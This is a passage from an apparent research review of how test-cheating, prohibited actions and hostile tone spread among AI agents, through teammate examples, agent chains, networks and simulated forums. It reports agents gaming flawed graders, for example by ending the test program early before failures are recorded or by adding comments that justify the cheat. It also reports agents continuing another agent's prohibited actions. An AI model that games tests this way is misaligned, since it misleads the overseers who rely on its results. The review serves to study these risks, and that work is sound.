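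Ozer and colleagues come closer to testing that. Their scripted teammate only described its cheating, so the agents had no code to copy, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often after the message. Most DeepSeek agents already cheated without the message, so few can have needed it to learn how.

Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal or common practice after the confession, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. For DeepSeek, the share rose from 2.1% to 35.6%. Agents often called cheating "the team norm" or the team's established practice rather than repeating the teammate's claim that everyone cheats.

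It is less clear that the excuse caused the cheating. Kimi K3 agents that cheated also gave the excuse more often after the confession (19.6% against 8.0%), although Kimi's cheating rate fell slightly. An agent can evidently pick up a justification for something it would have done anyway. Vaid's agents also often cited the accepted label in their reasoning, but he gives more weight to the label experiments because a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour.

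### Looking for permission inside a model

Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Vaid trained a probe to recognise the activations that occur when the text states that cheating on the tests is permitted. To build this kind of probe, a researcher subtracts the average activations without such a statement from the average with it. The result is a direction, and the probe measures how far new activations lie along it.

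On Vaid's scale, 0 is the score for working alone and 1 is the score for being told that cheating is permitted:

| What the model read | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| The same cheat without labels | 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

Both records therefore moved the model's activations part of the way toward those produced by explicit permission. The accepted label accounts for only 0.14 of the 0.49, and the intervals overlap, so the size of the label's effect is uncertain.

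A probe can show that two texts produce similar activations, but not why. This probe may respond to permission, or to anything that suggests getting around a test. The second possibility would explain why unlabelled cheating code already scores 0.35. A useful control would be a text that describes the same cheat but forbids it. If that text also scored high, the probe would not be measuring permission specifically.

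The probe also does not show that the model uses this information when it decides what to write. Researchers can test that by steering the model, which means changing its activations along the direction, and checking whether its behaviour changes. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Yibo Hu (2026) steered models along a direction that indicates whether their own first answer to a question was correct, then showed them that a panel of peers disagreed with them. Steering changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together, so it did not selectively help the models keep right answers and give up wrong ones. Researchers may therefore be able to read information from a direction without being able to use it to control the behaviour they expect.

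### What agents learn from the code

The strongest evidence that agents copy a cheat because it shows them a method comes from Vaid's Experiment 10. Most agents in it cheated after seeing five honest submissions and one cheat, all unlabelled. Neither following the majority nor continuing the most common pattern explains this result. Agents seem to have picked out the only submission that passed the tests.

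Experiment 1 also favours method over permission, because crediting the example cheat to an accepted teammate did not increase its effect. All the agents that cheated wrote their own code, so they took the idea from the example without copying its text. But the experiment was a weak test of attribution, because the experimenters had written the cheat. With 60 agents, the observed rate of 20% is also compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 32%.

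In Experiment 4, agents copied agent-written cheats much more often than experimenter-written ones. This is hard to explain if agents copy only to get a working method, because the author's style shouldn't then matter. Imitation could explain the difference, because a model may more readily continue text that resembles its own. Similarly, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models adopt a group's answer and found that they readily adopted answers close to their own but hardly ever adopted distant ones. Alternatively, the agent-written cheats may have looked more like legitimate solutions.

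Appearance mattered in the experiments by Hu and colleagues too. One of their tricks ends the test program early, before it records any failures. They gave agents either the original version of this trick or versions that a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had passed along. Comments justifying the trick became more frequent and more persuasive along that chain. The table shows how often agents with ten examples cheated while revising their code after a failed first attempt:

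| Model | Original source | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.9% | 29.0% |

The basic method was the same in both columns, so the increase may come from the justifications in the comments, which make the trick seem legitimate. The later code may also have been easier to adapt because a more capable model wrote it. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by deleting the comments and leaving the code unchanged.

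### How much of the effect is social?

The clearest evidence of a social effect in Vaid's experiments is that agents copied an accepted cheat 14 percentage points more often when he attributed it to a teammate than when he presented it as their own earlier attempt. The copying rate could not have risen any further.

For people, it may also matter which group the cheater belongs to. In the experiment by Gino and colleagues, students cheated more when an insider cheated and less when an outsider did, though no data are available for that experiment. None of Vaid's 17 experiments varied the cheater's group, but in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested the effect of group membership on wrong answers. They gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, preceded by seven identical wrong answers from other participants. The participants were either unlabelled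 or described as members of the model's own group or another group. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "Blue" and "Green".

Soffer and colleagues compare their results with a 1990 experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues. The percentages are rates of adopting the group's wrong answer:

| | No groups | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 58% | 8% |
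| Models answering directly | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Models reasoning first | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

Group membership shifted the models' answers in the same directions as people's, but by much less. When the models reasoned before answering, the average differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. Many agents reason before they act, so group labels may have little effect on them. Adopting a wrong answer is also different from breaking a rule.

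The results still count against imitation as a complete explanation. With the arbitrary colour labels, only 4.2% of answers followed the other group, compared with 13.3% without labels. The wrong answers were the same in both cases, so whether the models copied them depended partly on their source.

### Continuing bad conduct in the context

Research on emergent misalignment offers more direct evidence for imitation. In emergent misalignment, examples of one narrow kind of bad conduct lead a model to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this after retraining models on such examples, but it can also happen when the examples appear only in the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 questions, many of them on other subjects.

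The researchers presented the advice either as an assistant's replies to earlier prompts, with a space for the next reply, or as excerpts from documents to consult. The model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with the documents, and about 30 percentage points more often with the replies. For example, when asked about isolation after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off social support if it had seen the advice as replies. With the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

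Misaligned answers to the financial version also rose from 0% to 68% when the prompt asked the model to continue the documents' style. In a separate comparison, the same request produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained safe advice, so both the harmful text and the request to continue it were necessary.

An agent that opens a shared file normally receives it as tool output, which is closer to a document than to the agent's own earlier replies. Liu and colleagues also tested tool output. When they asked Gemini to continue the pattern, it did so whether the advice appeared as tool output or as its own replies. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers up to 35% of the time when the advice appeared as its own replies, but less than 2% of the time when it appeared as tool output. Without a request to continue, neither model gave misaligned answers more than 5% of the time.

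These findings suggest that imitation plays a limited role in Vaid's experiments, where agents read a file with no request to continue it. It may matter more in Hu and colleagues' study, which gave agents cheating submissions as references for their own code. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied heavily in that study and was also susceptible here, while GPT-5.5 showed neither tendency. Two models are too few to establish that the two are connected. Liu and colleagues also found no effect in Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

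#### Following a majority

Studies of conformity also bear on imitation, because a model needs neither permission nor a new method to agree with others. De Marzo and colleagues fitted one equation to how models chose between two opinions, A and B:

P(A) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here, m is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own leaning toward A. The tanh function produces an S-shaped curve. The model's own leaning can outweigh a small majority: if h is −0.4, the model favors B until 70% of the group supports A, when it is equally likely to choose either opinion.

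Some models ignore even a unanimous group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiment, in which actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. Three open models almost never followed the scripted group when the prompt described an ordinary task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83% of the time, while the two Llama models still resisted. In some transcripts, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct line length and then chose the group's answer anyway. Evidently, a model can read a text full of wrong answers without adding another. But a model that recognises an experiment on social influence may produce the expected result, which could mislead researchers.

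The number of examples doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. But in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), smaller open models changed their verdicts more often as more simulated peers disagreed with them. These models adopted their peers' verdict 75% of the time when it was "unsafe" and 17% of the time when it was "safe", although the two figures cover different mixes of items and models. If a similar asymmetry applies to cheating, a teammate who calls a cheat acceptable will have less influence than one who calls it wrong.

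### An experiment that would decide

Permission best explains why copying falls after an audit or an admission that the test is faulty, and method best explains why agents pick one working cheat out of six submissions. The main uncertainty is why unlabelled code goes with a 64% cheating rate. The agents may be learning the trick, continuing the text, or inferring from a teammate's conduct that cheating is allowed. The changes below would separate these explanations. The first three rows show what should happen to the increase in cheating after exposure:

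| Change to the experiment | Permission | Method | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the trick to every agent beforehand and forbid its use | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Replace the code with a statement that the system accepted a teammate's cheat, without describing it | Remains | Disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Keep the code, but state that it passed the tests and the team lead rejected it for breaking the rule | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
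| Add a useless quirk to the code, such as an odd variable name | Agents ignore the quirk | Agents ignore the quirk | Agents reproduce the quirk |

The experimenter should leave out the acceptance sentence, which encourages cheating by itself, and use a cheat written by an agent. Explaining the trick might also make it seem more acceptable, so the baseline agents should receive the explanation but see no violation. gpt-5.6-terra is the most suitable of the three models that Vaid tested with different numbers of cheats, because its cheating rate stayed well below the ceiling that gpt-5.6-luna reached.

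## Measuring spread along chains and through networks of agents

Violations may not grow even if one exposure has a large effect. Suppose reading a teammate's cheat raises an agent's chance of cheating from 0% to 90%, but only one agent reads each submission. Each cheat then leads to 0.9 further cheats on average, and has about a 53% chance of being passed on through six handovers. If ten agents read each submission, and reading a cheat raises their chance of cheating by 20 percentage points, each cheat leads to two more on average. Growth also depends on how much honest work surrounds the cheats and on whether copies influence other agents as much as the original did. Researchers therefore have to follow the behaviour over several rounds to measure its spread.

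### Chains after the original cheater has left

Hu and colleagues built chains of six coding agents, all running the same model. The first agent received three, five or ten submissions from a model trained to cheat. Each later agent received the same number from the agent just before it, for problems other than its own, and then wrote its own code. Every submission an agent received had passed the flawed grader, and the researchers neither removed the cheats nor selected for them. From the second agent on, the submissions came only from agents that had not been trained to cheat.

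On the full set of 163 problems, honest work generally diluted the cheats, because the agents solved many problems properly and those solutions also passed and went to the next agent. The researchers then ran chains on only the hard problems, which the model in question had solved in at most four of eight attempts without seeing anyone else's code.

On the hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains. With the trick that resembled supporting code, cheating rates stayed high for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and fell, but not to zero, for several other models. With the trick that ends the test program early, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as the chain went on, whether it saw three, five or ten references.

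The original source usually cheated by submitting only the command that ends the program. Later agents put the command inside otherwise normal code and added comments explaining why it belonged there. Claude Opus 4.8 measured the increase in justifications mentioned earlier by rating the comments in nine Gemini chains from 0 (no justification) to 5 (plausibly convincing to a careful engineer).

Those ratings are one model's judgement, but agents also copied the later code more often, even when they were not revising failed work. Qwen3-235B cheated in 87.1% of its first attempts when given ten references from the end of a chain, compared with 15.6% when the references came from the original source. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 43.8% and 18.6%. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated in either case (1.4% and 0.0%). The later code also spread better through a shared memory in which two agents recorded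 their work over 12 rounds. Qwen3-235B's cheating rate in that setup was 61.3% with the later source and 19.7% with the original.

### When a small share of cheats grows

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for growth. Their propagation factor is

R = k × θ₁ / u₀

where

- k is the number of references that an agent sees in each attempt
- θ₁ is the probability that an attempt produces a successful cheat when exactly one of the k references is a cheat
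- u₀ is the probability that an attempt passes without one of the known cheats when none of the references is a cheat, which is roughly the rate of honest success.

Suppose a small share x of the references are cheats. A fraction of about kx of the attempts will have a cheat among their references, so about kθ₁x of the attempts will produce one. Only passing work goes to the next agent, and about u₀ of the attempts pass. Cheats therefore make up about kθ₁x / u₀ of the next set of references, which is R times the previous share.

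For example, let k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.10, and suppose that each agent makes 1,000 attempts and 1% of the first agent's passing work consists of cheats:

| | Honest success 25% | Honest success 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's passing submissions | 250 | 800 |
| Cheats among them | 2.5 | 8 |
| Next agent's cheats | about 5 | about 5 |
| Cheats as a share of the next agent's passing work | 2% | 0.6% |
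| R | 2 | 0.625 |

The agents in the two columns are equally willing to copy a cheat. Cheating grows in one column and shrinks in the other only because less honest work passes in the column where it grows. A model that looks safe on easy problems may therefore sustain cheating on hard ones.

This filter also removes the upper limit of 1 on the slope, which applied to people when every violation in view had an equal effect. In the example with 25% honest success, R would be 2 even if each cheat added the same 10 points (50 for all five), because three quarters of honest attempts are removed before the next agent sees anything.

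No honest program can pass Vaid's impossible problems, so u₀ is zero and the formula breaks down. If a team working on such problems shared only accepted work, every entry in its record would be a cheat. Vaid's records generally included rejected work too, which gave the agents some honest code to read.

#### What the formula assumes

The result holds under four assumptions. Each reference is an independent random draw from the previous agent's passing work. An agent's chance of cheating depends only on how many of its references are cheats, and this relationship is the same for every agent in the chain. Agents never cheat when none of their references are cheats. Some honest work passes.

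The second assumption is the most doubtful. The cheats became more persuasive along the Gemini chains, so R can change from one agent to the next. The third assumption fits Hu and colleagues' problems, where they saw no confirmed cheats in the unexposed attempts they used to estimate R, but it doesn't fit Vaid's, where some models often cheated without an example.

Like the slope, R describes only what happens when cheats are rare, so cheating may still grow from a larger starting share even if R is below 1. R is also an average, so cheating can die out by chance even when R is above 1. If 25 of an agent's 100 attempts pass and one of those is a cheat, then with R = 2 the next agent will produce about two cheats on average, but about 13% of the time it will produce none.

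#### Testing the prediction

Hu and colleagues estimated θ₁ by giving agents one cheat and four honest solutions, and u₀ by giving them five honest solutions. They tested two Gemini models on all problems and on hard ones, using cheats with and without a justification in the comments. R was above 1 only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the cheat carried a justification. It was 3.40 in that case (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) and below 1 without the justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems was also the only one of the four combinations of model and problem set in which cheating grew along the chains. The share of cheats rose sharply between the second and third agents as justifications became common.

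This suggests how the code could become more persuasive without any agent trying to spread cheating. Agents copy a cheat more often when it comes with a justification, so justified cheats make up a growing share of what later agents read.

A second experiment tested the role of honest success more directly. The researchers mixed additional honest solutions into the work that Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed on, leaving the model and the hard problems unchanged. From separate measurements, they predicted that growth would stop when these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates from which references were drawn:

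| Supplied honest solutions among the candidates | What happened to cheating |
|---|---|
| None | It grew |
| 36% | It persisted |
| 53% | It declined |
| 69% | It declined, and all three chains stopped passing on cheats by the third agent |

This is better evidence than the comparison between easy and hard problems, because difficulty could also make an agent more willing to cheat. But it covers only one model and one trick, with three chains in each condition. The supplied solutions also made every set of references more honest, so the result doesn't show how an agent's own skill would affect its willingness to copy.

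### One planted cheater among 256 agents

In a chain, each agent learns from only one predecessor. In Experiment 14, Vaid arranged 256 agents in a network, each with six neighbours. He planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. The other 191 were live agents running gpt-5.6-luna. All agents in a network worked on the same impossible problem. In each round, they could see their neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

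On one problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. These figures come from networks in which the honest agents stayed silent, because warnings kept cheating lower. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none.

#### Where the early cheats came from

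The planted cheaters can't have caused most of the cheating in the first round. The reported sample sizes imply that the 11% comes from four networks with 764 live agents in all, so about 84 cheated. At most 24 of the 764 were neighbours of a planted cheater, so at least about 60 must have cheated without seeing anyone else do so.

Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran Experiment 13 to find out why. The failed work of honest teammates is a more likely explanation than team size. Seeing six such failures raised cheating from 0% to 14% in that experiment, while only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record. In the networks, the 64 planted honest agents produced failures from the start. If Vaid placed them at random, more than 80% of the live agents had at least one as a neighbour.

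Some agents probably found a cheat for themselves after seeing honest code fail, and their neighbours may then have copied them, so the rise from 11% to 30% doesn't measure how far one planted cheat can spread. A network with the same honest agents but no planted cheater would show how much the planted one added to the rise.

#### Differences between problems

Vaid also ran networks on a second problem, where no agent cheated in 3,055 observations. These count each live agent once per round, over four networks and four rounds. In about 70 of them, the agent would have had the planted cheater as a neighbour. The same model was apparently much less susceptible to the same kind of unlabelled cheat on this problem.

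This difference between problems probably explains part of the gap between 44% and 2%. If Vaid pooled both problems, nearly 3,000 of the agents without a cheating neighbour came from the problem on which nobody cheated. Including them would lower the 2% figure but hardly affect the 44%. On the first problem, the early cheats imply a rate of at least 8% among agents without a cheating neighbour in the first round. A gap between 44% and 8% would still be large, but much smaller than the published one.

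Neighbours can also influence each other. An agent might cheat without an example, a neighbour might copy it, and the first agent might cheat again in the next round. The first agent would then count as having a cheating neighbour, although that neighbour had learned from it. Comparing only the planted cheater's neighbours with other agents in the same network and round would avoid this problem, because Vaid chose where the cheating started.

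#### The shape of the network

Vaid also varied whether the networks were clustered or had randomly reshuffled links. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. Centola found the opposite for people joining a health forum, where registration spread further through clustered networks.

If cheating is a simple contagion, where one example is often enough, it should spread further in random networks. However, the sample sizes suggest that Vaid compared only two networks of each kind, and he says the design had little power to detect a difference. Experiment 16 is better evidence that one example is often enough, because a single accepted cheat had most of the effect of three.

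#### Predicting the network from smaller experiments

If a model always responded the same way to a given number of cheats, small experiments should predict what happens in the network. gpt-5.6-luna cheated 14% of the time in Experiment 13 and 76% of the time in Experiment 10, where one of six submissions was an unlabelled cheat. Assuming that seeing more than one cheat has no further effect, these rates predict that about three quarters of the live agents in a random network with 64 permanently honest agents will be cheating by the fourth round. The actual figure was 34% in the random networks on the first problem, and no agents cheated on the second.

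The prediction is rough, partly because the two experiments used different sets of problems. But an error this large means a propagation factor measured on one set of tasks may be badly wrong for another. To forecast spread in a real system, an operator would need to measure f(0), f(1) and so on with that system's own tasks.

### Comparing people and agents

The slope n[f(1) − f(0)], derived earlier for violations that are still rare, puts people and agents on a common scale. None of the studies makes this comparison, and it is only an illustration. The figures for people are the flag rates that Cheng and colleagues found on CNN.com, and those for agents come from Vaid's Experiment 16, assuming that each agent sees three submissions:

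| | Seen (n) | Rate after no violations, f(0) | Rate after one, f(1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenters on CNN.com | 4 | 2% | 7% | 0.2 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 3 | 44% | 96% | 1.6 |
| gpt-4.1 | 3 | 9% | 86% | 2.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 3 | 17% | 58% | 1.2 |

On these figures, a small outbreak would die down among the commenters and grow among all three groups of agents. If agents kept responding in the same way, cheating by gpt-5.6-terra would settle at about 60%, compared with 17% when agents see no cheats. The rate among the commenters would settle at about 2.5%.

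Several differences between the studies make this comparison less informative than it looks:

- Vaid controlled what the agents saw. The CNN.com figures are correlations that also reflect heated subjects, so the true slope for flagged comments is probably below 0.2.
- Readers flag only some troll posts, which lowers both rates for people and the difference between them.
- The cheats in Experiment 16 carried the word "accepted". Nothing comparable marked the comments as approved.
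- Cheating was the only way for an agent to pass the test, while a commenter had no similar reason to troll.
- The slope depends on how many submissions each agent sees. If agents saw only one, all three slopes would be below 1 (between 0.4 and 0.8).

The slope is also less informative for gpt-5.6-luna than for the other models. It describes growth while violations are rare, but violations are never rare for this model because 44% of its agents cheat before they see an example.

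These three models also do not represent agents in general. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, so its estimated slope is zero. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the difference between people and agents.

### Groups that settle against their own preference

Experiments on opinions have measured the whole response curve, including what happens when most of a group already behaves in a certain way. De Marzo and colleagues described each model by how strongly it follows the majority (β) and by how far it leans toward one of two opinions (h). At its steepest point, the curve plotting the next share against the current share has a slope of β. A group can therefore have two stable outcomes only if β is above 1 and the model's own leaning is weak enough:

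|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27, so the group can get stuck on the opinion it disfavours if it takes fewer than about 63% of the others holding that opinion to make each agent undecided. With a stronger leaning, the group always returns to the opinion it prefers.

The researchers checked this condition on 20 random pairs of opinions for each of nine models. Each simulation began with 95% of the agents holding the opinion that the model disfavoured. Groups tended to keep that opinion when the pair met the condition, and returned to the model's preferred opinion when it did not. About 60% of the pairs met the condition for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

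The same condition determines whether a temporary push has a lasting effect. The push lasted in the earlier test with 35 fixed-opinion agents, but on energy, 225 such agents moved a group of 50 away from renewables only until they left. In some other cases, fewer than 10% were enough to tip a group permanently.

The study doesn't show that this behaviour extends to rule-breaking. If it did, removing the original cheaters would not restore honest work. The agents only had to say which opinion they wanted to support, with no rule against either answer, no task to complete and no reward. "Misalignment" in the paper's title means that the group settles on the opinion its members would not choose if the group were evenly split. A model could follow a majority on energy policy and still report a faulty test when all its teammates had cheated.

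### Why group size matters

De Marzo and colleagues also tested three models in groups ranging from 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority's influence tended to stay the same or increase slightly, while the models' own leanings tended to weaken. Larger groups might therefore get stuck a little more easily.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines group size in a setting where agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group. Both agents in a pair choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

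For one pair of words, a single GPT-4o agent had no initial preference, but groups favoured one of the words more often as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early chance choices can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out, and small regularities in how agents respond to their memories decide it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

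A small pilot could therefore mislead someone testing whether cheating spreads. Three agents might usually stay honest even if 1,000 running the same model would almost always end up cheating, or the reverse. But a larger group isn't enough by itself to produce cheating, since there was almost none in Vaid's large teams with an empty record. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, size matters because agents respond to one another over many rounds.

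The agents gained by matching their partners, as in the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, so the result is limited evidence about cheating. Flint and colleagues also say that their measure concerns a group's departure from individual preferences, not misalignment with human values.

### An epidemic account with recovery

The models above mostly leave out the possibility that an agent notices a violation and stops. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, includes it in an account based on epidemics. In this account, an agent occasionally starts doing something unsafe on its own. Other agents may pick up the behavior from its messages or files, and affected agents may recover or be stopped from outside.

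Even a very rare start becomes likely in a large system. If each decision has a probability p of starting an unsafe course, the chance of at least one start in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 decisions, that is 63%. What happens next depends on

R₀ = d × q

where d is the average number of handovers an affected agent makes before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that the receiving agent continues the unsafe course. As in the disease models, R₀ must exceed 1 for a large outbreak. Faster recovery lowers d, so it can prevent an outbreak even if agents remain just as susceptible.

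Wu and colleagues measured susceptibility in 20 simulated workplace scenarios. In the main comparison, agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, depending on the model. When told to continue another agent's unfinished work that was already heading toward the prohibited action, they took it in 40% to 95% of tasks. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result. Agents that resist a direct request may therefore still continue another agent's violation.

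These rates alone don't establish that violations would spread. If q were 40%, an affected agent would have to hand its work to more than 2.5 others on average for an outbreak to grow. Even if q were 95%, handing it to one other agent would leave R₀ slightly below 1. The researchers wrote the unsafe histories with a model modified to refuse less, supplied them directly and ran each scenario once per condition. They did not measure how often agents would pass such work on or how quickly agents would recover, so they give no estimate of R₀ and say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak.

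## Testing whether hostile tone and antisocial attitudes spread between agents

Tests of hostility are closer to the original finding about trolling than tests of cheating are, but there are fewer of them. Most of their design comes from the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Researchers start copies of the same discussion with either hostile or civil comments, then add agents that have not been told to be rude.

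The hostile and civil openings should make the same argument, because otherwise agents may be reacting to the opinion rather than the tone. A third opening that disagrees politely would help separate the effects of opinion and tone.

Most studies measure hostility with an automatic classifier that gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. A reply such as "calling her an idiot doesn't help" may get a high score because it repeats the insult. Agents can only write such a reply after a hostile opening, so this error would look like contagion. To measure the error, researchers should have people label a sample of replies from both conditions without knowing which opening each agent saw. Classifiers and cut-offs also vary between studies, so the rates below are not comparable.

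### One hostile reply in a political thread

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, ran the experiment closest to this design. They took 200 posts from r/politics, a Reddit forum, excluding any that their classifier, Detoxify, rated as toxic. One agent, instructed to be either hostile or constructive, replied first. Other agents, told only to act as engaged users, then continued the discussion. Both versions used the same posts, speaker order and random settings, and the results excluded the first agent's own messages.

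After a constructive first reply, the other agents' average toxicity was about 0.001 or lower. After a hostile one, it depended on the shape of the discussion:

| Shape of the discussion | One hostile reply | Several hostile replies by the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each message answering the last | 0.269 | – |
| Tree, three answers to each message | 0.108 | 0.226 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.035 | 0.156 |
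| Tree, five answers to each message | 0.025 | 0.061 |

Hostility therefore spread to agents that had no instructions to be hostile. The effect was weaker in branching discussions, where agents also had more civil messages to read. How much weaker is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the effect in the three-answer tree runs from 0.01 to 0.22. Repeated hostility had a larger effect, but it all came from one agent, so the experiment can't show whether several hostile agents would have more influence than one persistent one.

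The hostility also faded as the discussion went on. In chains where agents could see the whole discussion, toxicity averaged 0.27 over the later messages but only 0.14 in the final one. When each agent saw only the message it was answering, the average rose by 0.17, but the final message scored only 0.017. Agents evidently reacted to the hostile reply, but their own replies did little to keep the hostility going. On this evidence, the propagation factor for hostility in such a chain is well below 1.

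Nobody appears to have repeated the human trolling experiment directly with language models. Turning Wang and colleagues' study into a replication would require starting each discussion with a fixed set of zero to three troll posts and having human judges label the replies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest on Detoxify and need checking against other classifiers and human judgement. A replication would also need more models. The chains and trees above used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In another version, where agents read a running digest of the discussion, a hostile first reply raised average toxicity by 0.17 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B. These two older models are a poor guide to how current models respond to insults, because models differ so much in how readily they copy cheating.

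### Agents that ignore trolls

Another set of simulated discussions produced nearly the opposite result. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) gave each participant a 30% chance of being told to act as a troll. The others didn't know who the trolls were. The number of trolls in each discussion varied by chance, so the researchers could see how the other participants responded to different numbers of them.

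The other agents ignored the trolls when given ordinary instructions to behave like human users, and did not become more toxic as the number of trolls grew. They became more toxic only when the researchers told them to respond to toxic comments. That instruction also made agents more toxic in discussions with no trolls, so the result is better evidence that agents follow instructions than that toxicity spreads between them.

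Several differences could explain why hostility spread in one study but not the other. Tsirmpas and colleagues used open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a different toxicity classifier. Their discussions also had several civil participants, whose messages may have diluted the trolling, as branching did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Running both sets of instructions on the same models and threads would show which difference matters.

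When Tsirmpas and colleagues let agents choose between replying and staying silent, the agents replied 97% of the time, so they did not stay civil by avoiding the argument. An experimenter who wants agents to walk away from a hostile thread, as people can, may therefore have to do more than give them the option.

#### Toxicity from a user's own posts

Agents do become toxic when their instructions describe them as people who write toxic posts. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to a tweet that the user it imitated had answered. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic.

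Agents that knew only the user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies, while agents given the user's biography and 30 earlier tweets wrote them more often. The two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the human rate. Most models' replies also tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt. If a reply were just another tweet in the user's usual style, it would be more toxic than all 30 about 3% of the time (1 in 31). The Google models' replies ranked at the very top much more often than that.

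This is weak evidence of contagion, because the prompt presented the tweets as the agent's own and told it to use them as a guide to tone. The result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models continue bad conduct more readily when it appears as their own earlier replies. Agents given only the user's leaning answered the same political tweets as the others and stayed mostly civil, so any hostility in those tweets seldom made their replies hostile.

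#### A forum where hostility did not build up

If hostile comments provoke more hostility, it should increase as a thread gets deeper. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, looked for this pattern in a simulated copy of a technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, using an uncensored model that would write abuse.

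Toxicity correlated slightly with reply depth (0.122), but the correlation was practically the same (0.121 to 0.127) when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real escalation. The whole correlation arose because comments were more toxic than the posts that opened the threads, and hostility did not increase further within a thread.

The threads may simply have been too short for hostility to escalate, since they averaged 2.5 messages, including the opening post. Tomašević and colleagues attribute the result to the design of the agents, which kept no memory between actions, so a hostile tone could not accumulate. That explanation is incomplete, because an agent replying in a thread could see up to three earlier messages. That is enough for hostility to pass from one message to the next, as it did when Wang and colleagues showed agents only one.

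The forum's assigned personalities also complicate a test of contagion, because an analyst who saw only the messages could mistake hostility that came from the agents' instructions for hostility they had picked up from one another. The researchers gave every agent a level of toxicity, and those with higher levels wrote more toxic messages. In a separate set of shorter runs, neutral personalities reduced average toxicity by 47%.

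### Social networks made up of agents

On public networks, researchers can observe agents outside an experiment, but the agents' operators choose their instructions and no one randomises what they read. The largest study of toxicity on such a network, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, covers about 7 million posts by 32,000 accounts on Chirper.ai, a site like X, from April 2023 to May 2024.

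On Chirper.ai, 31% of accounts posted something toxic at least once, and most toxic posts came from the many moderately toxic accounts. Among people, too, a few habitual trolls don't account for most of the abuse. However, the 31% is sensitive to classifier errors. The average account wrote about 220 posts, so if the classifier wrongly flagged one civil post in a thousand, about a fifth of accounts that had never written anything toxic would still count as toxic.

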